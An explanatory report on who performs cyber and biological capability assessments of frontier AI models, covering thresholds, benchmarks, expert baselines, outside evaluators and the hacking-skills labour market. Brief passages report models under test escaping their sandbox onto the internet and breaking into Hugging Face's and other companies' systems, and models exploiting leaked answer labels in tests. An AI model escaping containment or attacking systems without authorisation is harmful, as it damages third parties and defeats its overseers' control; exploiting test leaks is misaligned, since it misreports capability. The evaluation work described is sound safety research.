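# Why AI cyber assessment and AI biological assessment are staffed differently

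## How AI models are tested for dangerous abilities, and who does the testing

A capability assessment is a set of tests to judge whether an AI model could give serious help towards a given kind of harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both test whether a powerful new model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before they release it. Each company publishes the model with a system card, a report that describes the tests and their results.

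A test score matters so far as it helps someone decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Both companies have written policies of this kind. Anthropic built its policy on what it calls if-then commitments, under which the company should bring in stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which a thief could run a copy) if a model exceeds a certain level.

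Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can seek more evidence through a "deep dive", which may involve experts probing the model by hand, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study. Company leaders then accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

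Developers sometimes impose safeguards before they finish evaluating a model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that test results and expert assessments left it unable to rule out the highest level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements while the evaluation continued. OpenAI did not state that the model met the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Regulators also have an interest in the process, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents the company's risk assessment for the purposes of California and European Union rules.

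### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI has two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at Critical could introduce unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

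In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the gravest class of agents on the list of the US Centers for Disease Control, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

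In cyber, a model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits the scale of attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is rated Critical if, without human guidance, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. OpenAI still applied these definitions in September, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cyber and High in biology.

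Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy changes often. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, also from July, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that already exist in some form and have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

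The same card covers cyber in a separate chapter, outside the evaluations Anthropic runs under the policy. In its summary of the results, Opus 5 is more capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and less capable than Mythos 5.

The biological and cyber definitions require different kinds of evidence. Most of the biological ones concern what a person could do with the model's help, so a tester has to know what a novice cannot manage alone, or what a leading specialist knows that others don't. The second route to Critical in biology is an exception. The cyber definitions are largely about what the model can do by itself, so a tester can give it a computer to attack and watch what happens.

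### The jobs in an assessment

Somebody first has to describe the threat: who the attacker is, what they would attempt, and where the attempt would normally fail. In biology, OpenAI's hypothesis is that novices get stuck in the wet lab, a laboratory where people physically handle biological materials. Novices there lack tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as recognising from the look of a cell culture that something has gone wrong. All four of the tests that OpenAI runs for its High threshold in biology measure laboratory troubleshooting or tacit knowledge, so if novices in fact fail somewhere else, OpenAI would learn less from good scores than it supposes.

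Task writers turn the description into exercises with checkable answers. A common form in cyber is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise that the attacker solves by retrieving a hidden string, so that a program can score it. A model might receive the address of a practice website, for instance, and have to break into the site's database to read the string. The form comes from offensive security, the trade of finding and exploiting software flaws, where people use it for training and for competitions. (Penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, is one part of that trade.)

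Biological tasks need a different kind of author. For one OpenAI test, scientists with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model has to work out what went wrong. Other experts reviewed the 156 questions, and OpenAI chose procedures that nobody could find online, so that a model could not have read the answers in training.

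People who write dangerous test tasks have to consider information hazards, which are harms that could follow from spreading true information. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Another precaution is the proxy task, a safer task that testers use in place of the dangerous one because they think it needs similar skill. For example, gene therapists use a harmless virus to carry DNA into cells, and OpenAI and Anthropic both ask models to predict which altered versions of it will still assemble properly. A model's score on a proxy task cannot by itself show that the skill transfers to the dangerous task.

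Someone then has to build the test environment. In cyber this can be a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. A typical range might imitate a company's office network, in which the attacker starts on an employee's laptop and tries to reach a protected server. The builders need to make the range realistic and keep the model inside it. They have not always contained the model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many biological tests need much less. In one of Anthropic's, the model gets a data file, some standard scientific software, a graphics processor and two hours. In either field, the developer may also prepare a version of the model without its safety training, since testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer.

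A model's test score is hard to interpret without an expert baseline, which is the score human specialists get on the same test. Setting one requires recruiting specialists to take the test. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1% on a test of virology troubleshooting by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold for notable capability. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score that only the top fifth of the experts reached. A model that scored 25% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, though both are based on the same group of experts. The difference no longer matters in practice, because Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, but it shows that setting a baseline involves choosing which expert score to use as well as measuring how experts perform.

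The UK AI Security Institute relies on comparisons with human experience and completion time for its cyber tasks. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year's experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years. The completion times are experts' estimates.

Developers also have experts probe a model by hand, which they call red teaming, partly because fixed tests don't allow anyone to follow up on a strange answer. An expert can change the question, supply a missing piece or notice that a fluent reply would fail in practice. OpenAI's assessment of Astra included red teaming in both fields. In the cyber work, OpenAI's own staff attacked well-defended browsers and operating systems, and Irregular, an outside security firm, also ran tests.

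Laboratory instructions are harder to grade than a hidden string, which is easy to check. The UK AI Security Institute scores AI-written protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. An AI grader applies the scale, and the institute has had a selection of the protocols tried out in a wet lab to check whether the scores were valid. Anthropic sent the results of one biological design test to Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, which marked them on the same scale it had used for 57 human participants.

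Some tests need human subjects. An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model's help with people who do not. In one UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect on written plans, but it does not show whether the same people could carry them out in a laboratory, which would cost more to test. Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red teaming on biology for Opus 5, reasoning that the model's abilities did not exceed those of Mythos 5.

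The last job is to judge what the results mean, and that judgment can override the scores. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless judged it the weaker model for CB-2, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. One produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none after the model got caught up in checking its own work. Three runs are thin evidence, and Anthropic notes that it has not done such experiments at scale. Someone still had to decide how much they counted against Opus 5's good scores, which no automated test could do. OpenAI needed similar judgment in setting passing marks. It could find no obvious mark for three of its new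 biological tests, so it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### Employees, contracted evaluators and institutional partners

A developer can fill these jobs with its own employees. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its dedicated risk-assessment team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied disbanding it. In both accounts, cyber and biology now have separate senior leaders. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety.

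A developer's employees have the closest access to its model, but few of them may be virologists. The developer can turn to a contracted evaluator, an outside firm or nonprofit that it pays, or gives access, to test the model. Irregular tested Astra in cyber, and SecureBio tested it in biology. OpenAI's framework provides for independent third-party evaluation if OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

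Institutional partners are government bodies, national laboratories or research institutes that test models under a standing agreement. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 frontier systems across cyber, chemistry and biology. It ran the cyber-range tests on Opus 5. Its trends report combines results across models and does not compare particular developers, so readers cannot use it to find a given product's results.

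The three arrangements often overlap within a single test. Anthropic's own staff ran the long virology exercises on Opus 5, but the company had developed them with SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific contractor. "In-house" in a system card may therefore mean only that the company's staff ran the test, not that they wrote the questions without outside help.

Cyber and biological assessment both require rare skill. An expert-level cyber task calls for a decade of practice, and Anthropic defines its upper biological threshold by reference to a handful of specialists. Yet developers find that skill, pay for it and check its results very differently in the two fields.

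## What experts do in a cyber test and in a biological test

OpenAI tested Astra in both fields for the same release and published the results together in September 2026, so the tests allow a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of work. In the cyber tests, Astra could attempt a real attack or a step towards one. No biological test could end in a weapon, so OpenAI needed people to devise safer tasks and work out what score would be worrying.

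### Attacks that a program can score

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner never permitted. A program can check whether an exploit worked by testing whether the model retrieved a hidden string, as in capture-the-flag tasks. This check works even if nobody present understands how the model got in. The tester can also let the attack finish, because the target is a copy that nobody depends on.

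OpenAI used four public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The smallest, ExploitBench, has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) split the route from reaching a flaw to running the attacker's own code into 16 steps and wrote a program that checks each step without human judgment. The program draws new random values on every run, so a model cannot pass by repeating an earlier answer. For the scoring, Lee and Brumley only read some transcripts as a spot check. In May 2026, the best model they tested reached the last step on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Astra got the maximum score in OpenAI's test, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

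ExploitGym is much larger, with 869 tasks in the version OpenAI ran: 502 on ordinary programs, 181 on V8 and 186 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must build a working exploit and retrieve a hidden string. Partial progress earns no credit. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used less text. SEC-bench Pro tests the earlier step of finding the flaw. OpenAI ran the May 2026 version, which has 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, the equivalent engine in the Firefox browser.

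The fourth benchmark, SRE-Bench, has 262 program files without their source code, and the model has to work out how each one behaves. Six automatic checks determine whether it has succeeded. With four attempts at each file, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

A machine-scored test can still take experts a great deal of work to build. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote the 19 programs behind SRE-Bench from scratch, because a model might recognise a published program and skip the analysis. The work took people with an average of six years' experience more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. They also ran AI models on unfinished tasks to look for shortcuts. One early build contained a readable name that gave away part of the answer, so they removed the name and added a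 check for similar leaks. They can use the finished set to score one model after another with little extra work.

### Experts who were not allowed to help

The flaws in most benchmarks are already known, but OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI therefore had its own security experts use Astra to look for flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results. In ordinary research they would also share ideas and steer Astra towards promising parts of the code, but they could not do so in this test because the definition of Critical requires a model to work without human guidance.

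Astra had the browser's source code, common research tools and up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it had found several unknown flaws and built an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. On the operating system, Astra built an exploit within 12 hours that gave it higher privileges. A scoring program alone would probably have passed the first browser exploit, because it worked on the copy Astra attacked.

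Irregular, the outside security firm, ran a larger set of tests on real products. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a security objective that it can verify afterwards, without planting a flaw or preparing a route. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Another suite, CyScenarioBench, has ten long operations in which the model must plan several stages and recover from failures. Astra completed nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed six at least once, with an average of 27%. Irregular did not need a panel of human hackers for comparison in either suite.

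### Questions and predictions in place of weapons

OpenAI gave Astra questions about laboratory problems to test it against the High threshold in biology, which concerns help to novices. The largest set has 322 questions from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 16 possible answers. The strict marking helps explain why the 36 virologists in SecureBio's baseline scored so low.

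The question writers left out explicitly hazardous material. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model's results on the test, treats a score as evidence of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai said the test is also limited because it covers only a single reply. A person whose experiment had failed would more likely ask, try something and ask again. Cai also said that SecureBio compares models with virologists in their own narrow specialities, and that even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the median expert.

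OpenAI has three more tests for the High threshold. For one, its staff converted 108 multiple-choice questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, from the research organisation FutureHouse, into short-answer questions. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience took that test to provide a baseline. Twelve others took the second test, which has 156 questions drawn from 52 unpublished procedures. OpenAI built the third with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 questions covering every stage of making a biological threat. Some of the answers would require a search for the right specialist to ask, and others are known only to people who have tried the procedure, so only someone with that experience could have written those questions.

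The Critical threshold concerns expert work on new threats, so OpenAI asked Astra to predict experimental results that it could not have read. Velocity Bio, a company that develops laboratory tests for drug discovery, supplied unpublished measurements of 411 altered versions of a human protein. Astra saw about half of them and had to predict the rest. For the second test, an academic collaborator supplied measurements of how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter cells, taken with stand-in viruses that cannot reproduce. The third used data from an unpublished 30-day experiment on viruses that infect bacteria. The fourth was the one from Dyno Therapeutics on the harmless virus used in gene therapy.

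A program can score all four predictions against the measurements, much as it would check a hidden string. But a laboratory has to run the experiment before anyone can write the test, and it can only run experiments that are safe enough. OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus task is less relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands in for.

| Biological test | Astra's score | Indicative threshold | Where the threshold came from |
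|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% (63.1%) | 31% | Top fifth of 36 virologists |
| Published procedures, 108 questions | 41.4% (45.4%) | 54% | Top fifth of 19 scientists |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 63.3% (90.0%) | 80% | Experts' most common answer to each question |
| Unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 48.4% (63.5%) | 36.4% | Top fifth of 12 scientists |
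| Gene-therapy virus | 0.528 | 0.600 | Advice from OpenAI's staff and outside experts |
| Human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | Internal discussion and 14 outside experts |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.45 | 0.75 | Internal discussion and 14 outside experts |
| Viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 | A statistical baseline, internal discussion and 14 outside experts |

*Figures in brackets count Astra's refusals as correct answers. The last four rows give the best result from any version of Astra.*

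### How people set the passing marks

An indicative threshold is the warning score that OpenAI sets for each test in advance. For three of the question sets, OpenAI put it at the 80th percentile of the human panel, so whether a model reaches it depends as much on the panel as on the model. Astra fell short of the threshold on published procedures with 41.4% and passed it on unpublished ones with 48.4%. Either score would have missed the first threshold and passed the second, because the top experts did much better on the published procedures. The panels had only 19 and 12 people, so a few experts' scores determined each threshold.

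OpenAI reports no human scores for the four prediction tests. It used expert advice to set an indicative threshold for Critical on each test, and it calls these thresholds preliminary. Astra missed most of them by a wide margin, but on the gene-therapy test it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the advisers had settled on 0.500, Astra would have crossed that threshold. Crossing one of the four would not have decided the rating, but OpenAI would have had to explain why the result did not matter.

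The people running the test also have to decide how to score refusals. OpenAI trains Astra to decline some dangerous questions, so counting refusals as wrong can understate the model's ability. To get an upper bound, OpenAI counts each refusal as correct. On the Gryphon Scientific questions, this raised the score from 63.3% to 90.0%, a difference of 16 questions, and moved Astra from below the mark to above it.

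A later release helps show how far to trust the adjustment. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) covered GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as Astra but refuses less often and is offered to approved laboratories. It declined 9.4% of the Gryphon Scientific questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. It scored 78.3% without credit for refusals and 85.0% with it. Astra's plain score was therefore much too low, and its adjusted score was probably somewhat too high. The model's actual knowledge seems to be close to the 80% mark, and whether it falls above or below depends on how OpenAI counts refusals.

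With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution and noted that laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion. OpenAI had no such reservation about the cyber rating, for which it had working exploits as evidence.

People also have to decide which abilities to test. OpenAI held a two-day workshop for 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists, synthetic biologists (who design and build biological parts) and researchers who apply AI to biology. They helped OpenAI define the bottlenecks that someone creating a new threat would face, from having the idea to automating the laboratory work, and choose tests for each. Every score depends on these choices, because a model that fails a test for the wrong bottleneck could still be dangerous.

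SecureBio tested Astra separately and found little of the jump that Irregular had found in cyber. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On a test about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, it scored 65.9%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On another test, World Class Bio, it scored 61.6%, below its predecessor's 67.6%. Infobae reported that OpenAI lowered Astra's score on that test to 59.2% on 30 October because Astra had access to web search and the models it was compared with did not.

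### The two assessments by job

The table sets out the main jobs in the Astra assessment. "No figure" means that OpenAI and its partners give no headcount.

| Job | Field | Who did it | How many people | What settled the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Cyber | Mostly university researchers, some with co-authors at AI developers | No single figure; over 5,000 expert hours for SRE-Bench | A program, with an AI judge as well for ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro |
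| Writing tasks | Biology | Virologists, other scientists with doctorates, FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific | No figure | Answers that experts had written |
| Supplying experimental results | Biology | Dyno Therapeutics, Velocity Bio and academic scientists | No figure | Laboratory measurements |
| Providing a human baseline | Cyber | Nobody, in OpenAI's account | None | Not applicable |
| Providing a human baseline | Biology | Virologists and other scientists with doctorates | 36, 19 and 12 on three tests | The panel's 80th percentile |
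| Advising on passing marks | Biology | Outside experts, with OpenAI's staff | 14 outside experts | Discussion and a survey |
| Supervising open-ended attacks | Cyber | OpenAI's own security experts | No figure | A working exploit, which the experts checked |
| Outside testing | Cyber | Irregular | No figure | Whether the model met a security objective |
| Outside testing | Biology | SecureBio | No figure | Experts' answers, and expert review of some responses |
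| Defining threats | Biology | Scientific and biosecurity leaders | 25 at the workshop | No score |

### Judgment in cyber and machine scoring in biology

The division is less clean than the table suggests. Capturing the hidden string shows that the model got in, but not how. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured the string in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them. The choice of flaw would make no difference to a victim, but it matters to a tester who wants to compare models on the same problem, so an AI judge reads the record of each successful attempt. The paper tested two AI judges against human labels on 58 attempts, and one agreed with the humans on all 58 and the other on 56. In later use, the two judges disagreed on 19 of 313 results, and people decided those cases.

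Graders that rely on fixed rules make more mistakes than AI judges. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a common rule that accepts a result only if it crashes the flawed program and leaves the repaired one running cleanly. The rule rejected 204 of 464 valid results. The paper's own AI judge missed 13 valid results and wrongly accepted four, measured against labels that the researchers had corrected by hand. OpenAI still found the public grader too weak at tracing the cause of a crash, so it added another AI agent to check it. Experts therefore still help with scoring, but they can review a sample or a disagreement and leave the rest to automated graders.

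Deciding whether a flaw is new also takes judgment. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it recalled, so old vulnerabilities may inflate its score. OpenAI responded with a new set of tasks that uses only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra used two zero-days while attempting them. A program can confirm that such an attack works, but a person has to check whether the flaw has already been reported and then tell the software's maintainers.

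The hardest judgment in the cyber assessment is how to apply the words "many" and "hardened" in the definition of Critical. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into the official release of one browser and a hardened version of one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra ran its own code in one of Irregular's browser challenges, but Irregular had switched off a sandbox that ordinary users have. Both findings can be true because the targets and the time available differed. But two systems are not obviously "many", and no program could settle how many would be enough. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable given how quickly Astra succeeded, but people drew it from a few cases.

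Irregular's experts also have to estimate how difficult each challenge is, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a scoring system for this. The experts could confirm a successful attack much more reliably than they could predict its difficulty. Their estimates did not predict Astra's results very well. It solved 63% of the Easy challenges in FrontierCyber, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones. The top grade, Elite, was a better predictor, as neither model solved any of its seven challenges.

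In biology, programs do much of the scoring. They can mark Astra's answers to 322 multiple-choice questions without a virologist reading them, and can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements in moments. Such tests can leak answers, just as cyber tests can. In a protein test that OpenAI has now dropped, the model was not supposed to know how many of five candidates were correct, but some early versions worked it out from a label in the software that included the words "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by analysing transcripts, which is also how Lee and Brumley check for problems in ExploitBench.

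A correct answer is weaker evidence of real capability in a biological test than in a cyber test. On a SecureBio test of evading safety screening, one of Astra's responses was the first to earn full credit on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed it and raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability, so it remains uncertain whether it would work in practice. In a cyber test, someone could have run the response to find out. SecureBio does check some harmless work physically, and Cai mentions laboratory trials of protocols written by AI models. But a dangerous plan must not be carried out, so the best available evidence of whether it would work is expert opinion.

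OpenAI's ratings had the same split in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical in cyber and High in biology, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had by then added more biological tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test depends on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Once those academics publish, a later model could be trained on the answers, and OpenAI would have to find more scientists with unpublished results.

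## The market for hacking skill and the firms that draw on it

An AI developer that needs someone to write a hacking exercise or check an exploit can hire from offensive security, a trade much older than AI models that can hack. Since authorised hacking is legal and people discuss much of it openly, beginners can learn it at home and show an employer what they can do. As a result, many people can do ordinary testing. Far fewer can attack the hardest targets, and AI models are now good enough that evaluators increasingly need them.

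### Who buys attacks, and what makes them legal

A penetration test takes between six and ten days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*. Many firms charge by the day and charge extra for writing the report and retesting after repairs. The report is a large part of what the client buys. O*NET's *Penetration Testers*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, ranks documenting the findings as the job's most important task, slightly above finding the weaknesses.

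Some companies buy security tests because regulators require them. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms selected by supervisors must run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers imitate the criminals or states most likely to target the firm. Rules like this give testing companies steady work, even from clients that would rather not pay for tests.

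The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) estimates that 2,603 firms sell security products or services in the UK alone. Researchers identified the services of 2,494 of them from their websites, and 35% of those, or about 870 firms, mentioned penetration testing or red teaming. A buyer therefore has many firms to approach, although a website does not prove that a firm employs good testers. Of all 2,603 firms, 58% have fewer than ten staff.

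The owner's permission separates a tester from a criminal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has a similar rule. The contract for a test therefore lists the systems the tester may attack and any forbidden methods.

A bug bounty extends that permission to strangers. The company publishes rules, promises not to take legal action against people who follow them (a "safe harbour"), and pays for the valid flaws they report. The security company Sophos has a bounty programme that has been open to the public since December 2017. Its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* lists safe harbour as one reason for running the programme. The company believes security improves faster when researchers can report in good faith under clear rules.

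Researchers also study products without an invitation. Much exploit research raises few problems under anti-hacking laws, because someone who attacks a copy of a browser on their own computer is not breaking into anyone else's. In less clear cases, US researchers have had some protection since May 2022, when the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy did not change the law, and a company can still sue.

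Attacks by an AI model also require permission. Capability assessments normally run on the evaluator's own machines, so nobody else has to consent, but in 2026 some models under test got outside those machines and broke into companies' systems without their consent.

### How people learn the trade and prove their skill

People can practise hacking without a client. Capture-the-flag competitions provide purpose-built targets and rank the players, so a good result also serves as a reference. Published vulnerabilities provide harder material. After a company fixes a flaw, the person who found it often publishes an explanation of the attack, and a student can install the old version of the software and repeat the attack. Evaluators use the same public record to build benchmarks such as ExploitBench.

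A practical certificate helps an employer who cannot judge hacking skill directly. To earn the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate, a candidate has to break into several live machines in a laboratory network. Rapid7's *Why a 17-Year Veteran Pen Tester Took the OSCP* (2019) reported that a growing share of security businesses required new recruits to hold it. The certificate shows that someone can attack practice machines, which is close to the work an ordinary client wants, but it is much weaker evidence that they could break into an up-to-date browser.

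Formal education adds to the supply. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that about 6,000 graduates enter the country's security labour market each year, along with 2,500 people who come through certificates and private training and 600 who start apprenticeships. About a third of these newcomers come by a route other than a degree. The figures cover security jobs of all kinds, and only some of the newcomers go on to take jobs that involve attacking systems.

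Bug bounties let people earn money while building a track record. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, is one of the main marketplaces. The company reports that researchers on its platform earned $89.1 million between July 2025 and June 2026, and it counted 92,194 valid reports (HackerOne, 2026). Its *Securing AI in the age of autonomy* (2025) put the previous year's payments at $81 million.

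Most individual rewards are small. The median on HackerOne was $500 in 2023, according to Security Affairs' *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters*. Sophos has paid for fewer than one in five of the reports it has received (1,343 of 7,091), at an average of about $450. For a beginner, a record of accepted reports may be worth more than the money, because each one shows that a company checked the work and found it correct.

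Large technology firms pay much more. Google paid 747 researchers $17.1 million in 2025, an average of about $23,000 each, up from $11.8 million to 660 people in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. Spending on HackerOne is also uneven. Red Hot Cyber reported that the 100 highest-paying programmes accounted for $51 million in the year to June 2025, more than 60% of the total.

### How many people there are

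No official US figure counts penetration testers alone. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* counts them only within "Computer Occupations, All Other", a category for computer jobs that do not fit elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* counts the people who plan and carry out measures to protect computer systems. These analysts, who are mostly defenders, had a median pay of $124,910 in 2024. Employers do recruit many penetration testers, since CyberSeek (2025), which tracks US security vacancies, lists penetration tester among the top job titles.

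The usual worldwide figures come from *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), published by ISC2, a professional body for security workers. It estimated that 5.5 million people worked in the field and that employers needed another 4.8 million. The second figure is based on how many staff survey respondents said their organisations needed, and is not a count of vacancies. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) dropped the estimate of this shortfall because respondents now considered particular skills more important than extra people.

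The British government's study counts security staff at firms that sell security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Cybersecurity Pros Surges 194% in Four Years* reports a higher figure, which Socura, a security company, drew from official survey data on people's occupations. The figure is probably higher because it includes security staff at banks, hospitals and other organisations that don't sell security.

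| Group | Place and date | Number | Source and type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security workers of every kind | World, 2024 | 5.5 million | ISC2, a professional body's estimate |
| Information security analysts | United States, 2024 | 182,800 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, official |
| Computer jobs that fit no other category, including penetration testers | United States, 2024 | 472,000 | O*NET, official |
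| Security staff at firms that sell security | UK, 2025 | 69,600 full-time equivalents | UK government, official estimate |
| Security professionals at any employer | UK, June 2025 | 83,700 | Infosecurity Magazine, a vendor's analysis of official data |

All of these totals overstate the supply of attackers because they include people who write security policies, manage passwords or watch for alarms, most of whom have never written an exploit. Penetration testers must be a small fraction of the 5.5 million. There are still many of them compared with what AI developers need, since a developer can test a major model with the help of a firm of a few dozen people.

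### Irregular and the other evaluators

Irregular started in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Its founders are Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, according to Kovacs in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Lahav had been an AI researcher. By August 2026 the company had about 45 employees and was based in Tel Aviv, according to The Indian Express.

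Irregular announced its $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, in September 2025. That was a lot for a security start-up. By comparison, all of Britain's specialist security firms together raised £184 million in 2025, in 47 deals. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also claimed millions of dollars in annual revenue. Investors presumably expected a much larger business than testing a few models before release, and the company also designs defences for AI systems.

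Irregular describes its staff as a small team of AI scientists, research managers, champion debaters and security experts who have found vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. It advertises "nation-state cyber security expertise", the kind that governments use against one another. If this is accurate, Irregular hires from a much narrower group than the people who pass the OSCP each year.

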